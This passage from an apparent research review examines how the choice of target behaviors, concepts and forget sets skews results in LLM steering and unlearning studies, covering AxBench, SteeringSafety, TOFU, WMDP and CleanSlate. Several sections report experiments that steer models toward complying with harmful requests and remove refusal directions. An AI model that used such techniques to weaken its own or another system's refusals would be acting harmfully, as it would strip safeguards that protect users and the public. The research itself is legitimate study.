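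Bas and Novak's result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Braun and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Braun and colleagues used *d′*, which divides the gap between the groups by the spread within them, and cosine similarity, which ignores length. Bas and Novak used a raw gap, which can be large even when the groups overlap heavily. They describe this gap once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the training examples expressed the trait. If they used the second, their test didn't concern the model's activations.

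The two studies also measured success differently. Braun and colleagues compared each answer with the same model's answer without steering. Bas and Novak correlated separation with the final trait score, which doesn't show how much steering contributed. Chatbots tend to be agreeable even without steering, so a weak vector for agreeableness could still get a high score.

The training prompts may also matter. Bas and Novak built their vectors from prompts that encouraged or discouraged a behavior. In Braun's thesis, such instructions made the training differences agree closely on most datasets. If agreement was high for nearly all 50 behaviors, it couldn't help distinguish the ones that steer well from the ones that don't.

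The evidence suggests that a raw gap predicts steering success poorly, while agreement and *d′* predict success on multiple-choice questions for one model and one steering method. Whether they also predict success in free text is still unknown. Calculating both measures for the 50 behaviors, and scoring the change from unsteered answers, would do much to settle that question.

The results for the 50 behaviors also come from one model, one layer and one judge. Bas and Novak point out that syntax may depend on earlier layers than personality does. If so, steering at layer 15 would put writing in capital letters at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer differed little between behaviors, but they tested only multiple-choice questions and no stylistic behaviors. Bas and Novak also worry that the judge, GPT-4.1, may score a caricature higher than a subtle portrayal because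 the trait is easier to detect.

### Does steerability depend on the behavior or on the model?

Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Their rankings of the datasets by steerability in Llama and in Qwen had a correlation of 0.769. The correlation fell to 0.586 when they added text to the prompts that was not in the vectors' training data, such as an instruction to show or avoid the behavior. The rankings also agreed closely with those from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If this holds generally, testing on more models won't make up for a badly chosen set of behaviors.

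In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) stress the differences between models. They tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, because most steering papers had tested only a few.

Two of the methods they tested, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. Researchers show a model several examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, extract a vector from its activations, and insert that vector while the model does the task without examples. Da Silva and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. With settings close to the original ones, function vectors reached at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. An extensive search for better settings raised this to 52%. Task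 vectors reached that threshold in 35% of combinations.

They also tested DoLa on ten models. DoLa compares a model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer to favor factual answers. On one score from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B model from 26% to 32%, left Llama 2 7B at 29%, and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. The original DoLa paper had reported results only for the first Llama family, so its choice of models made the method look more effective, much as a favorable choice of target behaviors would.

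These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a rank correlation measures the order of the behaviors and ignores the size of the effects. If steering were half as strong in Qwen as in Llama for every behavior, the two rankings would still match perfectly. The correlation of 0.769 is also not close to perfect agreement. Its square is about 0.59, so the ranking in one model accounts for about 59% of the variation in ranks in the other. With the altered prompts, the figure is about a third.

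Da Silva and colleagues also used different methods and targets. They didn't test contrastive activation addition, and they tested the two vector methods on 11 word-pair tasks, such as antonyms, past tenses and translation, not on attitudes or personality traits. With function vectors, they found almost no consistent pattern across tasks and models, except that translation out of English steered poorly in many models. Which tasks steer best with this method therefore seems to depend on the model. The claim that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset is well supported for contrastive activation addition on multiple-choice questions in four models, but extending it to steering in general would repeat the mistake of generalizing from a narrow sample.

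Steering success may also depend on which questions a dataset uses to test a behavior. Braun's seven kinds of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. This suggests that the wording around the questions matters little. However, all seven used the same underlying questions for each behavior, so the results don't show whether sycophancy, for example, is hard to steer in general or only on one set of questions. Someone would have to write a second set independently and compare the results to find out.

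### Collateral damage depends on the target too

The *SteeringSafety* experiments covered five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers steered the models to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and then tested the kinds of behavior they hadn't steered. They summarized the unintended change as entanglement, the root mean square of the change in score over the set *P* of other datasets:

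$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring the changes prevents a rise on one dataset from canceling a fall on another. Dividing the intended effect by *E* shows how much a method achieves for each unit of unintended change. By this ratio, affine concept editing, which removes a direction from the activations and adds a fixed correction, could look excellent or useless depending on which of three behaviors a paper chose. Across models, the ratio ranged from 5.96 to 9.40 on harmful requests, from 2.00 to 4.08 on bias, and from −0.96 to 1.16 on hallucination. A negative value means that steering made the target behavior worse.

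Some targets also leave little room for improvement. Steering improved bias scores by less than 20%, which may be because the models already scored well. Results for hallucination varied with the kind of hallucination and the model. Claims with no basis in the prompt or the training data were largely unsteerable in Gemma and Qwen, but two methods improved accuracy by 50% over the baseline in Llama.

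Whichever behavior the researchers steered, the largest unintended changes were in social behaviors, such as sycophancy and efforts to prolong a conversation, and in moral and political judgments. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Researchers who test for unintended changes only with science questions would probably find very little, so they need to choose the behaviors they check as carefully as the behavior they steer. The direction of the changes also varied. Steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning.

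In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied how intervening on one behavior affects others, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment covered refusals of five kinds of request: harmful, copyright-related, sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. For each kind, they compared activations on matched prompts that led to refusal or compliance, and found the two directions in which the differences varied most. They then removed those directions from the model's activations and measured how its preference for refusing changed on all five kinds. This is a stronger intervention than adding a steering vector because it deletes part of the activation.

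Interventions on one kind of refusal often changed other kinds about as much as the intended one, and these effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, interventions on refusal of deceptive requests and of requests against policy also affected many other kinds of refusal, while interventions on refusal of harmful and sexual requests mostly affected only the intended kind. Two papers could therefore use the same method on the same model and reach opposite conclusions about its precision because one targeted deceptive requests and the other harmful ones.

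Sharma and colleagues tried to explain the pattern with two measurements. The first is the overlap between the directions for two kinds of refusal, which runs from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The second is how closely the directions for the behavior they intervened on align with the model's overall decision to refuse or comply. Overlap alone did not reliably predict the effect, since some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other and some with low overlap affected each other strongly. Strong effects occurred mainly when both measurements were high.

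The second result partly follows from the design. Sharma and colleagues filtered out the general decision to refuse before they measured overlap, but didn't filter it out of the directions they removed from the model. Removing directions close to that decision would naturally change every kind of refusal. The experiment also measured the outcome as a difference in probability between fixed labels such as "refuse" and "comply", so it doesn't show how far the spread would carry over into what the models write.

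## Can the choice of concepts reverse which method looks best?

Some behaviors are much easier to steer than others, but that alone doesn't bias a comparison between methods. If every method's score dropped by the same amount on the hard behaviors, the same method would rank first on any set of targets. The ranking can change when different methods do better on different targets. A dispute about steering with sparse autoencoders, which began in January 2025, is largely about which targets researchers test.

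A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to split a model's activations into many features. From an activation *h* it computes the strength *a* of every feature, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Each column of the matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, and researchers can use it directly as a steering vector. The features have no names, so a language model usually reads passages where a feature is active and writes a label for it.

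### Five hundred concepts from the autoencoders' own labels

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared autoencoders with other ways of controlling a model. They used two layers in each of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they sampled 500 feature labels from a public list and treated them as the concepts to steer toward. Most of the other methods learned each concept from examples that GPT-4o mini wrote to fit the label, while the autoencoder simply used the feature that had the label. A judge model then rated the steered answers 0, 1 or 2 for how well they included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent text (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

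$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question scores zero. The table gives each method's average score and the share of concepts on which it beat the autoencoder, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | Average score | Win rate against the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (a second model writes the prompt) | 0.894 | 94.5% |
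| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean (difference between average activations) | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the examples | 0.157 | 48.8% |

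Four other methods scored between 0.026 and 0.127. Wu and colleagues concluded that autoencoders, which scored less than a fifth as high as prompting, were not competitive.

This study's random sample is a strength, but it comes from an odd population of concepts. The labels include "Layout attributes in a UI design context" and "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", which few developers would ask for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean toward single words and miss higher-level ideas, and that this partly explains the autoencoders' low score.

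Drawing every concept from an autoencoder feature could put autoencoders at a disadvantage. If a label misdescribes its feature, the autoencoder steers toward something other than what the label says, while the other methods still learn the labeled concept, which is what the judge looks for. For the last row of the table, Wu and colleagues used the examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. This should have corrected wrong labels, but the score didn't rise, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, a feature that detects a concept well may not be a good steering vector.

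### Keeping only features that change the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use that distinction to filter features. One feature was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Strengthening another feature, for hair, produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

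Their output score measures whether a feature promotes its own words. They first list the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that the feature's direction favors most when they pass it through the model's final step. They then strengthen the feature sharply while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the score is the change in a rank-weighted probability:

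$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

This takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept. Arad and colleagues applied the filter to the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B and compared the results with the scores that Wu and colleagues had published.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
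| Autoencoder, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Autoencoder, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, published score | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, published score | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the published autoencoder scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They used a different judge and probably different instructions, since Wu and colleagues hadn't released theirs. Either difference could have raised the unfiltered scores.

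At layer 31 the filtered autoencoder overtakes ReFT-r1, but about three-quarters of the autoencoder's rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came before any filtering. ReFT-r1's score still comes from the old judge and is averaged over all 500 concepts. A fair comparison would require rescoring ReFT-r1 with the new judge on the concepts that passed the filter. The gain at layer 20 is better evidence that the filter finds features that steer well, though ReFT-r1 stays ahead there.

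### Concepts from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels as well. They took posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B, they measured how often it was active in each post and how well that frequency predicted each tag. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs.

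On several forums, the autoencoder did about as well as LoRA had done on the same model in AxBench (roughly 0.6), though it still scored lower than prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting clearly improved on those tags, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better, and LoRA might have improved too.

Both studies tuned the steering strength individually, although Jørgensen and Hansen stress their own tuning and describe AxBench as using one strength for all features. Wu and colleagues report choosing AxBench's strength separately for each concept, using half of that concept's ten instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen may have chosen better strengths, because they used 20 instructions and repeated cross-validation. But when they tested 100 random features with the old labels, their results were largely consistent with AxBench.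 The new procedure therefore probably explains little of the gain, leaving the features and the labels as the remaining explanations.

To separate these two, Jørgensen and Hansen compared their selected features with random ones, using the old labels for both. The selected features still steered better, even without the output-score filter, so simpler labels can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison doesn't hold the concepts fixed. A feature that matches the tag "baseball" probably had an old label about baseball, which may be easier to steer toward than a concept like the nature and condition of entities. Prompting the model with both groups' old labels would help show how much of the difference comes from easier concepts.

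The best evidence for the autoencoder is a comparison with prompting on the same tags. On the concept rating alone, the autoencoder nearly matched prompting, whereas it was clearly behind with the old features and labels. It fell short mainly on the other ratings. For example, when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with the "China" feature recommended sights in Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept, none for following the instruction, and zero overall.

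### When is it fair to filter?

Choosing a better feature for a concept that someone has already requested is part of the method. Dropping the concept along with its feature changes the target sample. Arad and colleagues did the second of these in their AxBench test, because the benchmark pairs each concept with one feature. Suppose a filter keeps a share *q* of the concepts. The average over all concepts is then

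$$m_{\text{all}} = q\,m_{\text{kept}} + (1-q)\,m_{\text{dropped}}$$

On AxBench, an answer without the concept scores zero. If the method leaves the dropped concepts unsteered, its average over the full list is at most *q* times *m*<sub>kept</sub>, which can't exceed the unfiltered average, so dropping the hard concepts doesn't help a user who needs all of them. The formula also gives a rough idea of how many concepts the filter removed. At layer 20 the average was 0.293 for all concepts and 0.546 for those that passed the strictest filter. If both averages come from the same answers, at most 54% of the concepts passed, and fewer if any of the dropped concepts scored above zero.

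Such a filter is still useful if a developer can use it to decide in advance which concepts to handle with prompting. The right test would use autoencoder steering for the concepts that pass the filter and prompting for the rest, then score the combination on the full list.

Researchers can compute a feature's output score before they see any steered answers to test questions, so using the score with a fixed threshold isn't selection on the outcome. It would become selection on the outcome if they tried several thresholds and reported the one with the best steering score. The output score is also a small steering test, and it is higher for features tied to particular words, so using it may shift the sample toward concepts that a model can express by repeating a word.

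Jørgensen and Hansen tuned two settings of their matching procedure by looking at steering results. They sensibly limited this to one layer and seven forums, and kept the other layer and four forums for checking. They couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so their positive result covers only Gemma.

A filter would need no steering tests if the autoencoder's weights predicted success. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) selected features linked to refusal and found the lowest strength at which each raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions lay close to many others tended to need less strength, perhaps because steering along one direction also pushes along its neighbors. The rank correlation between this closeness and the strength needed was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and −0.288 at the same layer of the 2B model, and it vanished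 at the deepest layer tested in the 2B model.

The measure can't yet replace testing each concept. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 30% of the variation in ranks. Khan and colleagues also studied features for only one behavior, after removing those with little effect on the output. They left side effects for later work, so their results don't show whether features that need less strength also steer well.

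### Simple topics, complex concepts and different tasks

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested methods on ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga, snow and San Francisco. One method was the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into scores for individual tokens. To steer with it, they raised a token's score and translated the result back into an activation. Across four models, the logit lens and a close variant generally made the chosen word appear more reliably than autoencoders, probes or ordinary steering vectors did. ReFT-r1, which they could test only on Gemma 2 2B, was an exception.

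The topics suited the logit lens unusually well, because its features are tokens and Bhalla and colleagues counted a success when the topic's word or phrase appeared in the text. They chose topics that were easy to measure, had labeled autoencoder features and existed in the logit lens vocabulary. They meant to test the methods under the easiest conditions, which is a reasonable way to find out whether a method works at all.

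Bhalla and colleagues then tried three more complex targets: religious references, gendered language and writing in French. Only prompting did consistently well across these targets and the two models they tested. For religion and gender, they could still use the logit lens by picking ten relevant words, such as "she" and "herself", but they couldn't apply it to French. A paper limited to topics like coffee would therefore recommend a method that can't be used on one of the harder targets. Despite the results on simple topics, they consider steering vectors and prompting more promising for real applications.

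The ranking of methods can also change between targets that are all of practical interest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four existing rules for choosing which autoencoder features to combine into a steering vector. The table gives their success rates on Llama 2 7B. The knowledge-conflict task tests which of two conflicting sources of knowledge a model follows.

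| Rule for choosing features | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in average activation | 68.5% | 59.7% | 80.8% |
| Largest difference in how often they are active | 68.9% | 47.4% | 73.1% |
| Both of these differences | 70.0% | 45.1% | 72.3% |
| Mutual information with the behavior | 69.7% | 65.6% | 76.6% |

On knowledge conflicts, the differences between rules are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so no rule is clearly best. Mutual information, a measure of how much a feature's activity reveals about the behavior, gave the best results on sentiment by 6 points, while difference in average activation gave the best results on detoxification by 4 points. Repeated runs on these two tasks varied by only about a point. Researchers who tested only sentiment would therefore recommend a different rule from those who tested only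 detoxification. The choice of model can also reverse the order. On Gemma 2 2B, the mutual-information rule came last of the four on both sentiment and detoxification.

Liu and colleagues also found that the features scoring highest under these rules aren't necessarily the best for steering. When they replaced half of the top 100 with random lower-ranked features, some of the resulting sets steered better.

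### How often could a method be made to look best?

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how far a determined author could exploit such reversals when comparing methods for forecasting time series, such as electricity use or monthly sales. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets. For each method, they then looked for small sets of datasets on which it ranked highest.

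Selectively choosing four datasets, a typical number in that field, could make 46% of the methods look best and put 77% in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still be put in the top three. Two neural networks ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but could come first on well-chosen sets of five.

These figures measure the opportunity to pick favorable datasets, not how often researchers do so. Roque and colleagues searched for the most favorable sets, whereas most researchers probably choose datasets for convenience or because earlier papers used them. The percentages also depend on how much the 13 methods differ, so they don't apply directly to steering. But many steering papers test only about as many behaviors as these forecasting papers test datasets, and steering results vary widely between targets.

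*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which presents a collection of datasets for classifying time series, gives a more extreme example with a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method did worse than the ordinary comparison on most datasets, but better on all 20 selected for the paper's demonstration. As the paper points out, an outsider can't tell whether researchers picked a subset before or after they saw the results.

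Reversals don't require a silly method or a large collection of targets. In this invented example, two steering methods receive AxBench-style scores on four concepts:

| Concept | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| Snow | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| French | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.775 | −0.05 |

Two papers could disagree about which method is better even if both measured every score perfectly. A paper that tests coffee and snow would report 1.05 for A and 0.70 for B, while one that tests politeness and French would report 0.40 for A and 0.85 for B. A scores higher on two of the six possible pairs of concepts, and B scores higher on the other four.

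If one method scores higher than another on every concept, no choice of concepts can reverse which has the higher average. Average scores don't show how close a comparison is to that case, but win rates help. In AxBench, prompting beat the autoencoder on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half, so very few sets of those concepts would favor the autoencoder. DiffMean also had a higher average than the autoencoder, but its win rate against it was only 58.7%, so a researcher who wanted to report the opposite order could probably find dozens of AxBench concepts that support it.

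## Which knowledge is hard to unlearn, and do the usual tests include it?

An unlearning method can remove one fact and barely affect another of the same kind. For example, Paris and Funafuti are both capital cities, but a model's training data mention Paris far more often. If all the targets in a benchmark appear about equally often in the training data, the score can't show whether the method would also work on knowledge that appears more or less often.

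### Facts that appear often in the training data

Krishnan and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by training small language models from scratch on short biographies of 10,000 invented people, each with a birthday, university, employer and other attributes. About a sixth of the people formed a high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often in varied wording. Another sixth formed a low-count group. The training data included everyone's biography, but it included questions and answers about only half of the people, none of them from these two groups. By the end of training, the models could still answer about 80% of the questions about each group.

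The researchers then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about one group at a time. They tested the models with the same questions and by giving them the start of a biography to complete. When they used gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the correct answer less likely, to remove people's employers from the smallest model, question accuracy fell below 20% for both groups. But the model's score for completing biographies stayed about 20 points higher for the high-count group. With questions alone, frequency would have appeared to make no difference.

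The pattern also appeared in larger models and with SimNPO, a method that pushes the model away from an unwanted answer less strongly as that answer becomes less likely. The larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but kept even more of the biographies. The pattern did not appear when the model was trained to reply "I don't know", because that training removed almost nothing, and biography completion stayed above 98% for both frequency groups.

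Because the people were invented and their attributes random, the two groups differed systematically only in how often their biographies appeared. Common and rare real facts also differ in other ways. A famous capital, for example, appears in more kinds of text and has more connections to other facts. Krishnan and colleagues then tested real facts in OLMo 7B, a model with public training data, and counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They compared common and rare facts about capitals and book authors, as well as facts from zsRE, a set of Wikipedia questions that knowledge-editing researchers use. The typical common fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one.

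For the same loss of general ability, the rare facts were consistently easier to remove than the common ones. With common facts, the model's score on reworded questions either fell less or fell while the model kept at least 99% of its original score on a true-or-false version. These results can't separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other properties that vary with it, but they agree in direction with the controlled experiment.

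### Facts from original training and facts added later

Most developers want to remove knowledge that a model learned during pre-training, its original training, whereas benchmarks such as TOFU test the removal of knowledge added later by fine-tuning. *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira et al., 2025) compared the two cases in LLaVA 1.5 13B, a model that answers questions about images and text.

In the first case, they fine-tuned the model on 100 invented people and then removed 50 of them. In the second, they chose 45 celebrities whom the model had already learned well and removed 20. They tried gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO, the method that SimNPO is based on. All three reduced the model's accuracy on the targets in both cases. But removing the invented people lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding by at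 most about 10%, while removing the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pre-training ties a person to much of the model's other knowledge, so it is hard to remove only that person. This is plausible, but the two cases differ in other ways. The celebrities are also famous, so how often they appear in the training data could explain part of the gap. For the invented people, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a few added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They don't mention using it for the celebrities. If they changed all of the weights there, that alone could have done much more damage.

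Another of their experiments shows how much it can matter which weights are updated. Gradient ascent lowered the general score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it could change both the language model and the layer that connects it to the image encoder, but to 48.8 when it could change only the language model. A fair test of whether the origin of knowledge matters would remove knowledge of equally familiar people learned at each stage of training, and would update the same weights each time.

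Even so, a gap this large adds to the doubts about testing unlearning on TOFU's fictional authors, which models learn about through fine-tuning. A method that removes this knowledge cleanly could still badly damage a model when used to remove knowledge from pre-training, and TOFU scores don't measure that damage.

Fine-tuned knowledge can also be hard to remove. When Kawakami and colleagues split the 50 invented people into five groups and made the model unlearn one group after another, it had lost almost all of its general ability by the end. Real removal requests would probably arrive over time, so a benchmark that removes everyone at once can make a method look more practical than it is.

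### What happens when only the forget set changes?

Researchers who worked on image classifiers noticed this problem before most of the work on language models. They usually tested unlearning by removing randomly chosen training images. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, found that results varied considerably from one random choice to the next, and that random sets gave little idea of how badly a method could do. They therefore searched for the worst case. Let *w* mark each training image *z* with 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from a small penalty term, the search solves

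$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(z_i;\,\theta_u(w)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = m$$

Here *m* is the size of the forget set, θ<sub>u</sub>(*w*) is the model after it has unlearned the chosen images, and ℓ is its error on an image. The search selects images that the model still classifies well after the method has supposedly removed them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, forget sets chosen this way produced lower forgetting scores than random ones.

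Low scores on such sets don't always mean a method has failed. A classifier trained on many similar photographs of cats can recognize a particular one it wasn't trained on. The search will therefore tend to find ordinary images that the model can classify from the rest of its data. The same problem arises with language models when a deleted fact follows from facts they are supposed to keep.

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, adapted this search to language models. They first found a few TOFU examples that unlearning removed easily and a few that it didn't. For both groups they identified the circuit, meaning the connections inside the original model that contribute most to its answers. They could then rate any other example by comparing its circuit with these two:

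$$D = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

The terms *s*<sub>E</sub> and *s*<sub>H</sub> are an example's similarity to the easy and hard circuits, respectively. A score near 0 predicts that the example will be easy to remove, and a score near 1 predicts that it will be hard. Hard examples tended to use longer paths that lay closer to the model's output.

Cheng and colleagues used the scores to build an easy and a hard forget set from TOFU, then ran four unlearning methods on each without changing any settings. The table gives unlearning efficacy, which is 100 minus a score for how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. The model scored 22.0 before unlearning.

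| Method | Easy set | TOFU's own set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff (gradient ascent plus training on retained data) | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Average | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three forget sets, so the choice of set doesn't affect the ranking if every method is tested on the same one. Comparing scores between papers that use different sets can mislead. NPO on the easy set and UNDIAL on the hard set both score 57.9, although UNDIAL is 14 points better than NPO on TOFU's own set. The choice of set also changes the gap between methods, with NPO beating GradDiff by 10.6 points on TOFU's own set but by only 2.5 on the hard one.

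The easy and hard reference examples came from trial runs with the GradDiff objective, so it isn't surprising that GradDiff does worse on the hard set. Scores fell by 18.3 points for NPO, 17.6 for SimNPO and 10.4 for UNDIAL, which is better evidence that the examples are hard to unlearn in general. The hard set also lowered scores for retained knowledge and general knowledge by an average of 2.4 points each.

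The model learned all of TOFU's authors in the same round of fine-tuning and saw each about equally often, so neither frequency nor origin easily explains these differences. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that examples are harder to remove when the model has memorized them strongly or represents them much like examples it should keep. Scores in TOFU's forget set closely match those in TOFU as a whole, so the benchmark isn't skewed toward easy authors, but its average hides how widely scores vary between authors.

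### From a removal request to a forget set

All of these experiments give the method a list of examples to forget. Someone who asks a company to stop its model from reciting a song usually can't provide such a list, because copies and quotations of the song may be scattered across the training data. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark for studying how to find the examples, which covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts and 50 books.

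A search of part of OLMo 3's training data found 94% of the words of "Never Gonna Give You Up" inside exact matches of five or more words. The matches came from at least 147 documents, including lyrics pages, a code file, a programming answer that used the song as filler text, and a restaurant review. A work someone wants removed can also contain older text. "Red Terror", a 2025 song by The Weeknd, quotes a poem from 1910 that was already in the data.

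To measure whether a model can recite a work, Jha and colleagues gave it 100 characters *x* and calculated the probability of the exact next 100 characters *z*, one token at a time:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.001. For each model, they then requested the removal of up to 50 works that it could partly recite. They searched the model's training data or similar data for matching text and used the results as the forget set for an unlearning algorithm.

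The next table shows results for one of the search methods. Each cell gives the reduction in extractable passages from the requested works, which should be high, followed by the reduction for all other works, which should be near zero. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that gives lower scores to the unwanted words. RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text toward a random direction.

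| Model | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% / 51.2% | 100.0% / 91.8% | 97.0% / 94.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.0% / 2.9% | 97.8% / 79.6% | −0.2% / 6.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6% / 2.1% | 96.7% / 79.0% | 1.6% / 5.0% |

On the same forget set, OLMo lost 1% or 98% of the requested passages, depending on the algorithm. The choice of model mattered just as much for RMU, which removed nearly all the passages from Llama and none from OLMo. RMU appeared to succeed on Llama because it severely damaged the model, whose accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 51% to 2%.

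No combination removed the requested works without also removing others. Every run that eliminated at least three-quarters of the requested passages also eliminated at least 69% of the extractable passages from other works. This held even when Jha and colleagues skipped the search and put the test passages into the forget set. With those passages, SimNPO eliminated 96% to 100% of the requested passages across six models, but also 72% to 100% of the extractable passages from other works.

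The experiment may exaggerate both problems. SimNPO made one pass over the data while the other two algorithms made two, and its weight on forgetting was an eighth of theirs. These settings could explain some of the difference between algorithms. The retain set also contained only Wikipedia text, so nothing in training directly preserved the model's knowledge of other songs. Adding other lyrics to the set might have saved some of that knowledge. Jha and colleagues didn't test this because they kept the retain set fixed to isolate the effect of the forget set, which was reasonable for their question.

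Songs and books also gave different results. With the test passages as the forget set, SimNPO suppressed 99.5% of the extractable passages from other songs, but 66.9% of those from other books. This may be because songs share more stock phrases with one another, though each request included only one or two books on average. A benchmark based only on the Harry Potter novels would miss most of the problems that can occur with lyrics.

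For hazardous knowledge, the forget set is usually a collection of documents chosen by experts. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tested whether a language model could write one given only a subject's name. GPT-4o mini divided the subject into 10 areas, listed 20 points per area at each of four levels from elementary school to PhD, and wrote five textbook chapters on every point. The researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

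The same unlearning method can produce very different results with different forget sets on the same subject, so knowing only the subject and the method isn't enough to predict whether unlearning will work. In one comparison, the forget sets about biosecurity were WMDP's expert collection, a textbook written by a model, and a simple list of key facts from the same model. RMU reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 71.0% to 27.8% with the expert documents and to 49.2% with the textbook. With the list of key facts, accuracy was almost unchanged at 71.2%.

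Zhu and colleagues describe their machine-written textbooks as comparable to the expert collections. That is fair for cybersecurity, where the two had similar overall scores in four of six combinations of model and method, and each was clearly better in one of the other two. In biosecurity, the expert documents did better in five of the six combinations. The textbook about Harry Potter did better than excerpts from the novels. If the researchers had tested only one of these subjects, they could have concluded that machine-written forget sets are worse than the alternative, about as good, or better, depending on the subject.

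### Does the model lose the claim or only some answers?

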